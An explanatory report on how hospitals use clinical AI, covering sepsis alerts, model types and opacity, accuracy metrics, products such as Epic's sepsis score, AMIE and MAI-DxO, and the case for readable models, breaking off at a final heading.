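# Hospital AI That Nobody Can Fully Explain: How It Is Used, Understood and Checked

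## How clinical AI works, and what is not understood about it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient. Simple forms, such as drug interaction warnings, follow rules that a person wrote. Much of the newer software uses models trained on the records of past patients. Hospitals use these models to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and suggest diagnoses. Often neither the clinician nor the developer can explain why a model produced a particular result for a patient.

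Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was in the emergency department listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol required immediate intravenous fluid for flagged patients. Then Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that the charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, Hart refused, and a physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) gives a different ending, in which the woman received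 a slow infusion of fluid. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case and described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of staff.

Neither account reports whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag may well have been correct. The danger came from the treatment that the protocol called for in response. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, says in Scientific American that the models work mostly from the electronic record, which leaves out much of what a nurse notices, such as how a patient walks or answers a question.

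### Four kinds of model

The models hospitals use vary greatly in size, but all of them use stored numbers, called parameters, to turn numbers about a patient into an output. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the outputs are as close as possible to the known correct answers for a set of cases.

Logistic regression is the oldest and simplest kind. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total z into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a sepsis model starts every patient at z = −4, then adds 0.7 for a high lactate (a blood test that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen) and another 0.7 for fast breathing. Each 0.7 doubles the odds. A patient with neither finding has a risk of about 2%, a patient with both has a risk of about 7%, and anyone with the list of weights can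 redo the sum by hand. This makes it a readable model, one simple enough that a person can see how each input changed the output. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a regression that estimates whether a patient having an obstructive colon cancer removed will need a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen for the bowel.

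A decision tree sorts patients with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lactate is above 2 and, if so, whether the patient is over 65. Each branch ends in a number. One small tree is as easy to read as a flow chart but usually predicts poorly on its own. Boosting combines many trees, often hundreds. The computer fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds the trees' numbers together. This method picks up combinations that a plain regression misses, such as a heart rate that matters only when blood pressure is low. But nobody can follow several hundred trees at once, so the combined model can't be read like a flow chart.

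Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, list the inputs to the second version of the sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic record systems: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. They trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and it then scored every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Larger networks do not automatically do better on this sort of data. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) compared several methods of predicting septic shock, the gravest stage of the illness, and found that boosted trees beat the deep neural networks.

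AI that reads scans has to find patterns across many dots, because a single dot in an X-ray means nothing alone. The computer receives the image as a grid of brightness values, which a neural network passes through a series of layers. The early layers typically slide small patches of weights across the grid, and each patch responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine those responses into larger shapes, and the last layer turns them into a probability, such as the probability that a nodule is present. Nobody designs the patches, whose weights begin as random numbers. For each batch of training images, the computer compares the output with the expert's labels, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. Similar networks read heart tracings. Van Calster and colleagues mention one that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular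 heartbeat, from tracings that show a normal rhythm. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a review of AI in neurosurgery, a network that classifies brain tumours may hold millions of parameters, and it is not easy to identify the image features that led to its diagnosis.

A large language model is also a neural network, trained to predict text. It breaks a passage into short pieces and represents each as a list of numbers. Its layers combine information from these lists to produce a probability for every possible next piece. The model picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Further training on examples and human ratings turns this into a system that answers questions. Language models appeal to hospitals because much of a patient's record is prose. Dutta and colleagues note that newer sepsis models use them to extract a suspicion of infection, or signs of confusion,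 from doctors' and nurses' notes. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but it generates those one piece at a time too, so they may not match the computation behind the answer.

### Four things that "not understood" can mean

A model is opaque when a person cannot follow its path from input to output. Writers on medical ethics tend to list three causes of opacity. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, name deliberate concealment, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and the size or complexity of the model, and *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* gives much the same list. A slightly different division is more useful to someone looking at an alert, because the remedies differ.

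A vendor may keep its model secret. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* (2025) reports that intellectual property clauses limit the sharing of source code and architecture for breast-screening AI. Epic makes full details of how it developed its sepsis model available to its customers, but this does little for outside researchers. Secrecy doesn't depend on a model's complexity, since a vendor can withhold even a regression that would fit on a single page. Contracts and regulation can remove this barrier by requiring disclosure.

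**Complexity.** Full disclosure of a large network's workings would not help much. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out that even the most complex algorithm's inner workings can in principle be described completely, but people may still not understand the description. Hatherley and colleagues separate two forms of the problem. First, experts may be unable to say how the training data produced the parameters, since the result is sensitive to tiny changes, including the order of the examples. Second, they may be unable to say why a particular input led to a particular output, because there are too many parameters for anyone to hold in mind. Clinicians usually complain about the second form.

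**Alerts without reasons.** Sometimes the software has the reasons for an alert but does not show them on the screen. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that she disagreed with. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The test came back negative. The hospital replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. From what Beebe could see, the model might have been a short regression responding to three abnormal values. If so, a better display would solve the problem. It would help much less with a deep network, because any reasons it listed would have to come from a separate method that may itself be wrong.

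**No theory of failure.** Nobody can predict from the mathematics of a trained network which new patients it will fail on. The lists above omit this cause, which is the hardest to remedy.

Mathematicians did have a partial answer for simpler models. In the 1980s computational learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs, produced a bound that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate. Measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the family can attach every possible combination of labels. Then any model in the family that fits the training cases perfectly will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that the number of training cases is at least

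C × (VC dimension / ε) × log(1 / δε),

where C is a constant. Modern networks break this in two places. They are so flexible that the formula asks for far more cases than anyone has, and yet many of them perform well, for reasons outside the theorem. The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, which in a hospital means the same mix of patients, scanners and habits. Even where it holds, it limits the share of errors and does not pick out the patients who will suffer them.

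Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the second gap with photographs of cats and dogs. Suppose the top-left pixel was red in every training picture. A network might have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it might have learned a rule that does so when the pixel is red but swaps the answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, and classical theory gives no reason to prefer the first. No one expects a real classifier to fail in exactly this way, but something similar has happened with chest X-rays. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which models for detecting COVID-19 relied on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the film, or on how the patient was positioned. These are shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but have no medical connection with it. The paper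 also cites a model of deaths in intensive care for which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Such visits do carry information, but they would become a less reliable predictor if a hospital changed its visiting rules.

Theorists are working on this gap but have not closed it. Aaronson and colleagues propose using sparse models, which depend on only a few of the available features. If the truth also depends on only a few features, and the new cases resemble the old ones on every feature that either the truth or the model uses, then a guarantee for the old cases carries over to the new ones, however much the other features have changed. This condition is hard for hospitals to check, because the cases must be similar on the features the model uses as well as the medically relevant ones, and nobody can tell which features an opaque network uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),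 a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that classical bounds neither explain why large networks work on natural data nor address a change of population. *Neural Expansion* (October 2026) offers a new geometric account, arguing that existing ones often lack a mechanism.

| Kind of model | Can the vendor keep it secret? | Too complex to read? | Can the screen leave out what it used? | No theory of failure on new patients? |
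|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | No, unless it has very many inputs | Yes | Partly: classical bounds cover patients like those in training, but not a changed population |
| Boosted trees | Yes | Yes, beyond a few small trees | Yes | Partly, and the bounds weaken as the trees multiply |
| Image-reading network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, and any reasons it writes may not match its computation | Yes |

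A regression can also go wrong on new patients, but a reader who finds a weight for priests' visits in its list can question why it is included.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Where theory can't guarantee how well a system performs, developers and hospitals have to measure it. They choose a threshold, flag every patient whose score reaches it, and compare the flags with the patients' eventual diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. A nurse responding to an alert needs the positive predictive value. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, it is calculated among flagged patients, while sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients grouped by diagnosis, which nobody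 knows yet when the alert goes off.

A system's sensitivity and specificity can both be much higher than its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are right. Suppose a ward system monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 60%, it finds 24 of them and misses 16. With a specificity of 85%, it also raises false alarms for 144 of the other 960. Only 24 of its 168 alerts, about 14%, are right, mainly because sepsis is rare among these patients. If 490 of the 1,000 had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 79% of the alerts right. These invented figures are not far from real ones. In a population where 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 20% at a sensitivity of about 60%.

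Whether 14% is too low depends on what the alert triggers. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true ones, weighting each false alarm by the harm it does. If the alert prompts a second look at the patient, and finding one case of sepsis is worth nine needless checks, the 144 false alarms offset 16 of the 24 true ones, leaving a net gain of 8. If the alert triggers something riskier, such as a large dose of fluid, and one find is worth only four false alarms, the false alarms offset 36 finds. That is more than the system makes, so the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off.

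Lowering a model's alarm threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. In the septic shock comparison in *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, one boosted-tree model raised only 590 false alarms in more than 61,000 negative instances but missed 2,351 positive ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the positive instances.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a model's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every ADNEX risk estimate were divided by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, the AUROC would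 stay the same, even though a woman who almost certainly has cancer would look safe.

Checking a model's calibration reveals that fault. A model is calibrated if its stated risks match observed rates, so that 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more malignant tumours among the women than its risks implied. Some scores are not probabilities. In the Massachusetts study, a sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, but someone reading it on screen could mistake it for one.

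All such figures describe a model's performance on the patients tested, and three more terms concern whether that performance holds in other settings or over time. External validation is a test on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. In silent mode, a hospital runs the model on live patients without showing staff its output, as Dutta and colleagues did. Drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters a model's performance after testing.

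A hospital could have all these numbers and still be unable to say why its software flagged a particular woman in the emergency department. Researchers disagree about what a developer or hospital must show before a clinician acts on an output that nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable, and found no agreement and no movement towards it over time. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, and others who share her view want hospitals to use readable models for decisions this serious, so that clinicians can check the reasoning themselves. Those who side with the philosopher Alex John London accept an opaque model once rigorous tests have shown that it is accurate, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they do not know. Others hold that a model has an effect only through the people, screens and procedures around it,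 so they want evidence that the whole arrangement is safe where the hospital will use it.

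## Where hospitals use AI, and which firms supply it

Hospitals use three kinds of AI for decisions about patients: image readers, risk scores inside the electronic record, and assistants built on language models. Image readers and risk scores have been routine for years. Most 2026 announcements concern assistants, but several of the best-known assistants have never been used to advise on a patient outside a study.

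### Image readers

Image-reading software receives a scan soon after it is taken, usually through the hospital's image archive. Its output appears in the program the radiologist already uses, and may be an outline around a suspected nodule, a score for the whole image, or a flag that moves the scan up the queue. The radiologist accepts or rejects the finding and signs the report, so the doctor who ordered the scan may never learn that software was involved.

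A queue flag carries a different risk from an outline because it affects only when someone looks at the scan. If the software misses a bleed in the brain, the bleed goes undiagnosed while the scan waits among the routine ones. Some stroke software also sends the images to the phone of a specialist, who decides whether to transfer the patient for clot removal. According to NHS England, every stroke centre in England was using AI to analyse brain scans by September 2025.

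People usually measure the size of this market by the number of products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. *AI in Clinical Settings* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, puts the number at more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. Roughly three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. The count doesn't show how many hospitals, if any, use each product, and it leaves out the many risk scores and assistants that firms sell without clearance. The suppliers include scanner makers, such as GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers, and specialist firms, such as Aidoc and Viz.ai.

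### Risk scores inside the record

A risk score requires no new test because it uses data that staff already enter in the patient's record. It appears as a number beside the patient's name on the ward list, or as an alert when someone opens the chart. A sepsis alert usually goes to a nurse, who may have minutes to act on it under a protocol. A readmission risk score goes to whoever plans the patient's care at home, who may have days to question it.

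The US government's health IT office reported in 2025 that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The figures come from a survey that hospitals filled in themselves. A hospital that uses one predictive score on one ward can answer yes, so the survey shows how many hospitals use the technology but not how many decisions it affects.

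Epic supplies the record system in about 42% of US acute-care hospitals, according to a 2025 report by KLAS, a health technology research firm. This gives it a large advantage over other sellers of risk scores, because a hospital can switch on Epic's sepsis model without connecting another company's software to its patient data, and the alerts appear on screens that staff already have open. Hospitals use the model routinely, but they have measured very different results from it. In August 2025 Epic announced Art, an assistant for clinicians that summarises patient charts and drafts notes, which puts the company in competition with makers of language-model assistants too.

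### Assistants that work from the chart

San Juan Regional Medical Center, a community-owned hospital that serves a largely rural area around New Mexico, began using an assistant called Wellsheet in January 2026. According to TechTarget's *Clinical AI gains ground in a resource-constrained hospital*, the software summarises information from the patient's record and links it to treatment pathways, risk calculators and UpToDate, a reference work on current evidence for doctors. It does this inside the record, so doctors no longer have to leave the chart to look up a general article. Wellsheet's maker says more than 100 hospitals use it.

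Carlo Hallak, the physician who oversees information services at San Juan, told TechTarget that the hospital will never have enough nurses or doctors and needs tools that bring the right data forward. He stressed that the software organises information and leaves the treatment to the clinician, but choosing what a busy doctor reads first also affects the treatment. If a summary for Adam Hart's patient in Nevada had left out her failing kidneys, a doctor who relied on it would have had less reason to hesitate over the fluid. San Juan plans to judge the software by length of stay and the efficiency of discharges. Hallak also hopes that staff will notice deteriorating patients earlier, but none of these measures would directly reveal a bad summary.

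Software that drafts notes from recorded consultations can influence decisions indirectly. Wondrasek reports that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, has installed one such product, Abridge, across 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. The doctor signs the note, which then becomes part of the record. Some newer sepsis models extract signs of infection or confusion from notes, so a mistake the doctor misses in the draft could alter a risk score later in the patient's stay.

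OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the general-purpose models ChatGPT and Claude, released health products in January 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health lets members of the public connect their medical records to the chatbot, while its ChatGPT for Healthcare is for hospital staff. OpenAI named Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles among the first institutions to receive the hospital product. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare connects the model to outside sources, including PubMed, the main index of medical research.

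Wondrasek describes both firms' products as production systems and credits ChatGPT Health with tens of millions of health queries a day. People at home type most of these queries, so the figure indicates how often patients may arrive with a chatbot's answer in mind but doesn't measure use on wards. A hospital's name on a customer list is also weak evidence of clinical use, because staff can use the same account to shorten a letter or to choose an antibiotic. Microsoft launched a similar consumer product in March 2026, Copilot Health, which combines medical records with data from wearable devices, according to Fitt Insider's *Microsoft Launches AI Health Copilot* (2026).

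### How Google trained AMIE

Google has published far more about its own medical assistant, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which it does not sell. AMIE is a language model that interviews a patient, lists possible diagnoses and suggests what to do next. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google trained the first version.

They began with existing material, including 11,450 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, 65 clinicians' summaries of intensive care notes, and transcripts of 98,919 real consultations with more than 1,000 American clinicians. They used about 89,000 of the transcripts for training and the rest for checking. Transcripts alone had two weaknesses: real conversations are full of interruptions, slang and half-finished references, and even a very large collection contains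 few examples of rare diseases.

Tu and colleagues had AMIE generate its own consultations. For each of 5,230 conditions, a search engine retrieved 60 passages about who gets it, its symptoms and how doctors manage it. A general language model discarded the irrelevant passages, and AMIE turned the rest into invented patients, each with a history, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The researchers then produced each conversation by running three copies of AMIE with different instructions. One answered as the patient, another asked questions as the doctor without having seen the patient's details, and a third decided when the consultation had ended.

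A fourth copy, the critic, received the correct diagnosis and commented on the doctor's replies. The researchers instructed it to check whether the doctor had been empathetic, had avoided repeating questions, had not revealed that it was a chatbot, and had asked enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses and narrow them towards the right one. AMIE then redid the consultation using those comments. The researchers added the improved conversations to the training data, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle with the new version. Each round produced 11,686 conversations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones.

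This let AMIE practise on diseases that most doctors seldom see. But the same model created the patients, questioned them and graded the questioning. If it had wrongly learned that a disease nearly always causes fever, its simulated patients would tend to have fever and its critic would be unlikely to flag the error. Patients based on web descriptions are also likely to be more typical than real clinic patients.

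AMIE prepares each reply to a patient in three steps. It first analyses what the patient has told it, including which diagnoses fit and what information is missing. It then drafts a reply and revises the draft before sending it.

In the 2024 test, 20 primary care doctors and AMIE interviewed by text chat actors playing patients in 149 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures. The format favoured AMIE because, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, the doctors were not used to consulting by text.

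Google has since tested AMIE in a clinic. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes how 100 adults with new, non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE online before their appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Physicians watched every chat live by screen sharing and could stop it, but never had to. AMIE had no access to the patient's record and could not examine anyone. Afterwards it sent a transcript and a summary to the patient's own doctor, who made the decisions. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the visits took place between April and November 2025, and doctors were able to read the transcript before the appointment in 44 of the 98 cases analysed.

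The second direction was video. Spoken consultations are hard for a language model because careful reasoning takes time and patients dislike long silences. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among three agents running at once. One talks to the patient, another updates the possible diagnoses and notes what to ask next, and the third reviews the sound and picture for signs such as laboured breathing. In a study of 300 consultations, raters judged the system about equal to primary care doctors, but every patient was an actor, and actors cannot fake some of the most important physical signs. Automated tests outside the study also found occasional errors of perception and reasoning.

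AMIE remains a research system. In February, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger test with Included Health, an American provider of remote care. An ethics board had not yet approved the test. By August, Palepu and Schaekermann were describing it as ongoing.

### Microsoft's orchestrator and the Mayo Clinic model

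Microsoft sells dictation software and radiology tools to hospitals, according to Inc. Russia. Its best-known medical AI, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is still a research project. MAI-DxO coordinates several language-model agents that work through a case in stages, as a panel of doctors might, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The underlying model can come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or another developer.

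A study in *Science* in October 2026 tested Microsoft's system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency department cases. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports an accuracy of 83.2% on the difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for doctors, and 80.3% on the emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for doctors. No patients took part, and another AI agent answered the system's questions using the written record of each case.

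The gap between 83% and 36% overstates what a hospital would gain. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the doctors were generalists working alone with reference materials, whereas a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. Most of the accuracy also came from the underlying model. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the difficult cases and ordered tests costing an estimated $8,400 per case. Microsoft's layer added about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case. On the emergency cases, it did not significantly change accuracy or cost.

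How much the orchestrator helped also depended on the model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 72% on the difficult cases without the orchestrator and nearly 87% with it, according to Inc. Russia. Without the orchestrator, the newer model did worse than GPT-5. A hospital that had tested the system with one model could not assume it would perform the same after the supplier switched to another.

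Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that tested AMIE. Patients who consent will use it alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

Microsoft's other large project is a model for healthcare that it is building with the Mayo Clinic, a non-profit hospital group based in Minnesota. Mayo Clinic (2026) announced the plan on 2 June. Mayo will own the model and is contributing patient data with identifying details removed. Mayo's clinicians will use the model first, and Microsoft intends to offer it to other organisations later through its cloud service. Wondrasek puts the training data at 54 million patient records, a figure that does not appear in Mayo's announcement.

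No hospital can buy the model yet, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has given different impressions of when it will be ready. *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* (Duffy, 2026) reports that in June he expected it to take "many years" to make the model accurate enough for high-stakes questions. By October he was giving 2027 as the release date, according to Inc. Russia. The statements could both be true if Mayo's staff get a first version in 2027 and Microsoft spends years refining it afterward.

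| Product | Supplier | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | Epic | Routine use |
| Wellsheet | Wellsheet | In use; the maker claims more than 100 hospitals |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | OpenAI | Released to hospitals in January 2026 |
| Claude for Healthcare | Anthropic | Released in January 2026 |
| AMIE, text version | Google | Under study with patients |
| AMIE, video version | Google | Tested on actors only |
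| MAI-DxO | Microsoft | Tested on written cases; hospital study planned |
| Healthcare model | Mayo Clinic and Microsoft | Announced and in development |

### Watson for Oncology

An earlier assistant, IBM's Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals on several continents before its reputation collapsed. IBM built it in the 2010s, after its Watson computer won the television quiz Jeopardy! against human champions. A doctor entered a cancer patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid, and provided supporting literature.

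Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the program largely on hypothetical patients, pairing each with the treatment they would choose, rather than on the outcomes of real patients. In 2018 STAT, a health news site, described internal IBM documents in which the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The program could at best reproduce the preferences of doctors at one wealthy American hospital, so its agreement with them was no evidence that patients would live longer.

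A hospital in Denmark dropped the Watson program after its doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. Other hospitals complained that the advice was based on American drugs and habits, or that specialists already knew it. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson adviser, then shelved it before it reached routine use.

The documents also contained advice that IBM's own reviewers considered unsafe, such as giving a man who was already bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. That patient was hypothetical, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said the case was part of testing. The case therefore doesn't support Wondrasek's claim that hospitals received unsafe recommendations that nobody detected for years. The better-supported explanation for Watson's failure is that it gave experienced oncologists too little they could use. IBM sold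 most of its health data business in 2022.

### Streams

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, used no machine learning in its first hospital product. Streams, a phone app it developed with the Royal Free group of London hospitals, warned doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The app applied a rule that the NHS had already adopted nationally. The rule divides a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, by the patient's usual level, a calculation any doctor could check. If a patient's level rose from 80 to 130, for example, the ratio was about 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so the app sent an alert with the patient's earlier results.

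The Royal Free had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney injury, partly so that the company could test the Streams app. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital, which was legally responsible for the records, had broken the law, chiefly because it had not adequately told patients that their records would be used this way. The regulator did not rule against DeepMind. It imposed no fine and let the app continue, but it required the Royal Free to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit. Google announced in 2021 that it was withdrawing Streams.

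## The case for models a clinician can read

A doctor could check any alert from Streams by dividing one creatinine level by another. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks developers could and should make models for most serious decisions almost as easy to check. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objected to the growing habit of training an opaque model and then adding a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to account for the model's output. She wanted developers to build a readable model from the start, so that people who know the subject could find its mistakes before it harmed anyone.

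### Why not explain the opaque model?

Suppose a hospital uses a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the two agreed on every patient, the hospital could drop the opaque model and use the simpler one to make predictions. If they disagree on some patients, the explanation is wrong about those patients. Rudin considers an explanation that matches the original model 90% of the time. A clinician can't tell whether her patient is among the other 10%, so she has reason to doubt both the explanation and the original model.

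An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly without describing how the model calculates them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score calculated by a secret formula, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, and a score built from those two could produce the same pattern.

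Rudin's argument works best against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but many explanations are only partial. The statement that a patient's lactate raised her score can be true without being a model of anything. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, and saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image, are also partial explanations. Rudin replies that these often omit what the user needs, since knowing which part of an image affected the output doesn't tell anyone how it did so.

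A readable model also helps staff combine its output with information it doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, if Adam Hart had been able to read the sepsis model in Nevada, he could have seen whether it accounted for his patient's failing kidneys.

### The asthma rule

The best-known evidence for reading a model before using it comes from a mid-1990s research project. The researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

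Another method in the project learned written rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner (Caruana, 2017, talk slides). This earlier, more intensive care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

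The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get urgent treatment and so appear to be safe. The team chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, they could fix that by changing one weight.

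An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The test patients had received the same urgent care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have predicted their deaths more accurately than one that didn't. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to change that care. A trial in which the model decided admissions might have revealed the error, but the trial would have had to send people with asthma home to do so.

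No hospital used the networks this way, so the harm remained hypothetical. The case is still strong evidence for Rudin's view, because reading the model revealed a fault that measuring its accuracy did not.

### Adding up curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with a generalized additive model. It replaces each fixed weight of a logistic regression with a curve:

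log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the patient's risk, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. β₀ is a baseline, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, such as age and temperature, and each f is the curve for one input. In a plain regression, ten more years of age add the same amount to the log-odds at 30 as at 70. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat until about 50, climbs steeply from the mid-sixties and levels off around 90. A clinician can look at that curve and judge whether it makes sense.

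The computer makes a prediction by reading one value off each curve and adding the values. The hypothetical patient below is old and has low blood pressure and a history of asthma.

| Term | Log-odds as trained | Log-odds with the asthma term set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Asthma | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | −1.0 | −0.5 |
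| Risk | 27% | 38% |

The last row gives the risk for each total, calculated as in logistic regression. If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 30%, it would send this patient home using the original model but admit her using the repaired one.

Setting the term to zero is only a rough fix. Untreated asthma raises the risk, so the right value is above zero, but it can't be estimated from the data because so few of these patients went without urgent care. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the term by hand. That would give the term the right sign, but its size would be based on clinical judgement, not measurement.

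Some effects depend on two inputs together, so the researchers added a few terms for pairs of inputs. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The effect of a pair can be drawn as a coloured grid, which is readable but harder to read than a curve. The final model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs.

Reading those terms revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably because they too led to earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, and the researchers discovered that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and entered zero. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary for the American Association for the Advancement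 of Science, Caruana says that the rule-learning method of the 1990s had missed the chest pain problem, but he believes the neural network had learned it. If so, the team was right to worry about faults they couldn't see, though the episode also shows that a readable model can miss a problem that a different readable model reveals.

Microsoft Research has since developed this approach into the Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns its curves from boosted trees. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it comes in a free software package, so a hospital with a data analyst can try it on its own records.

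### Does readability cost accuracy?

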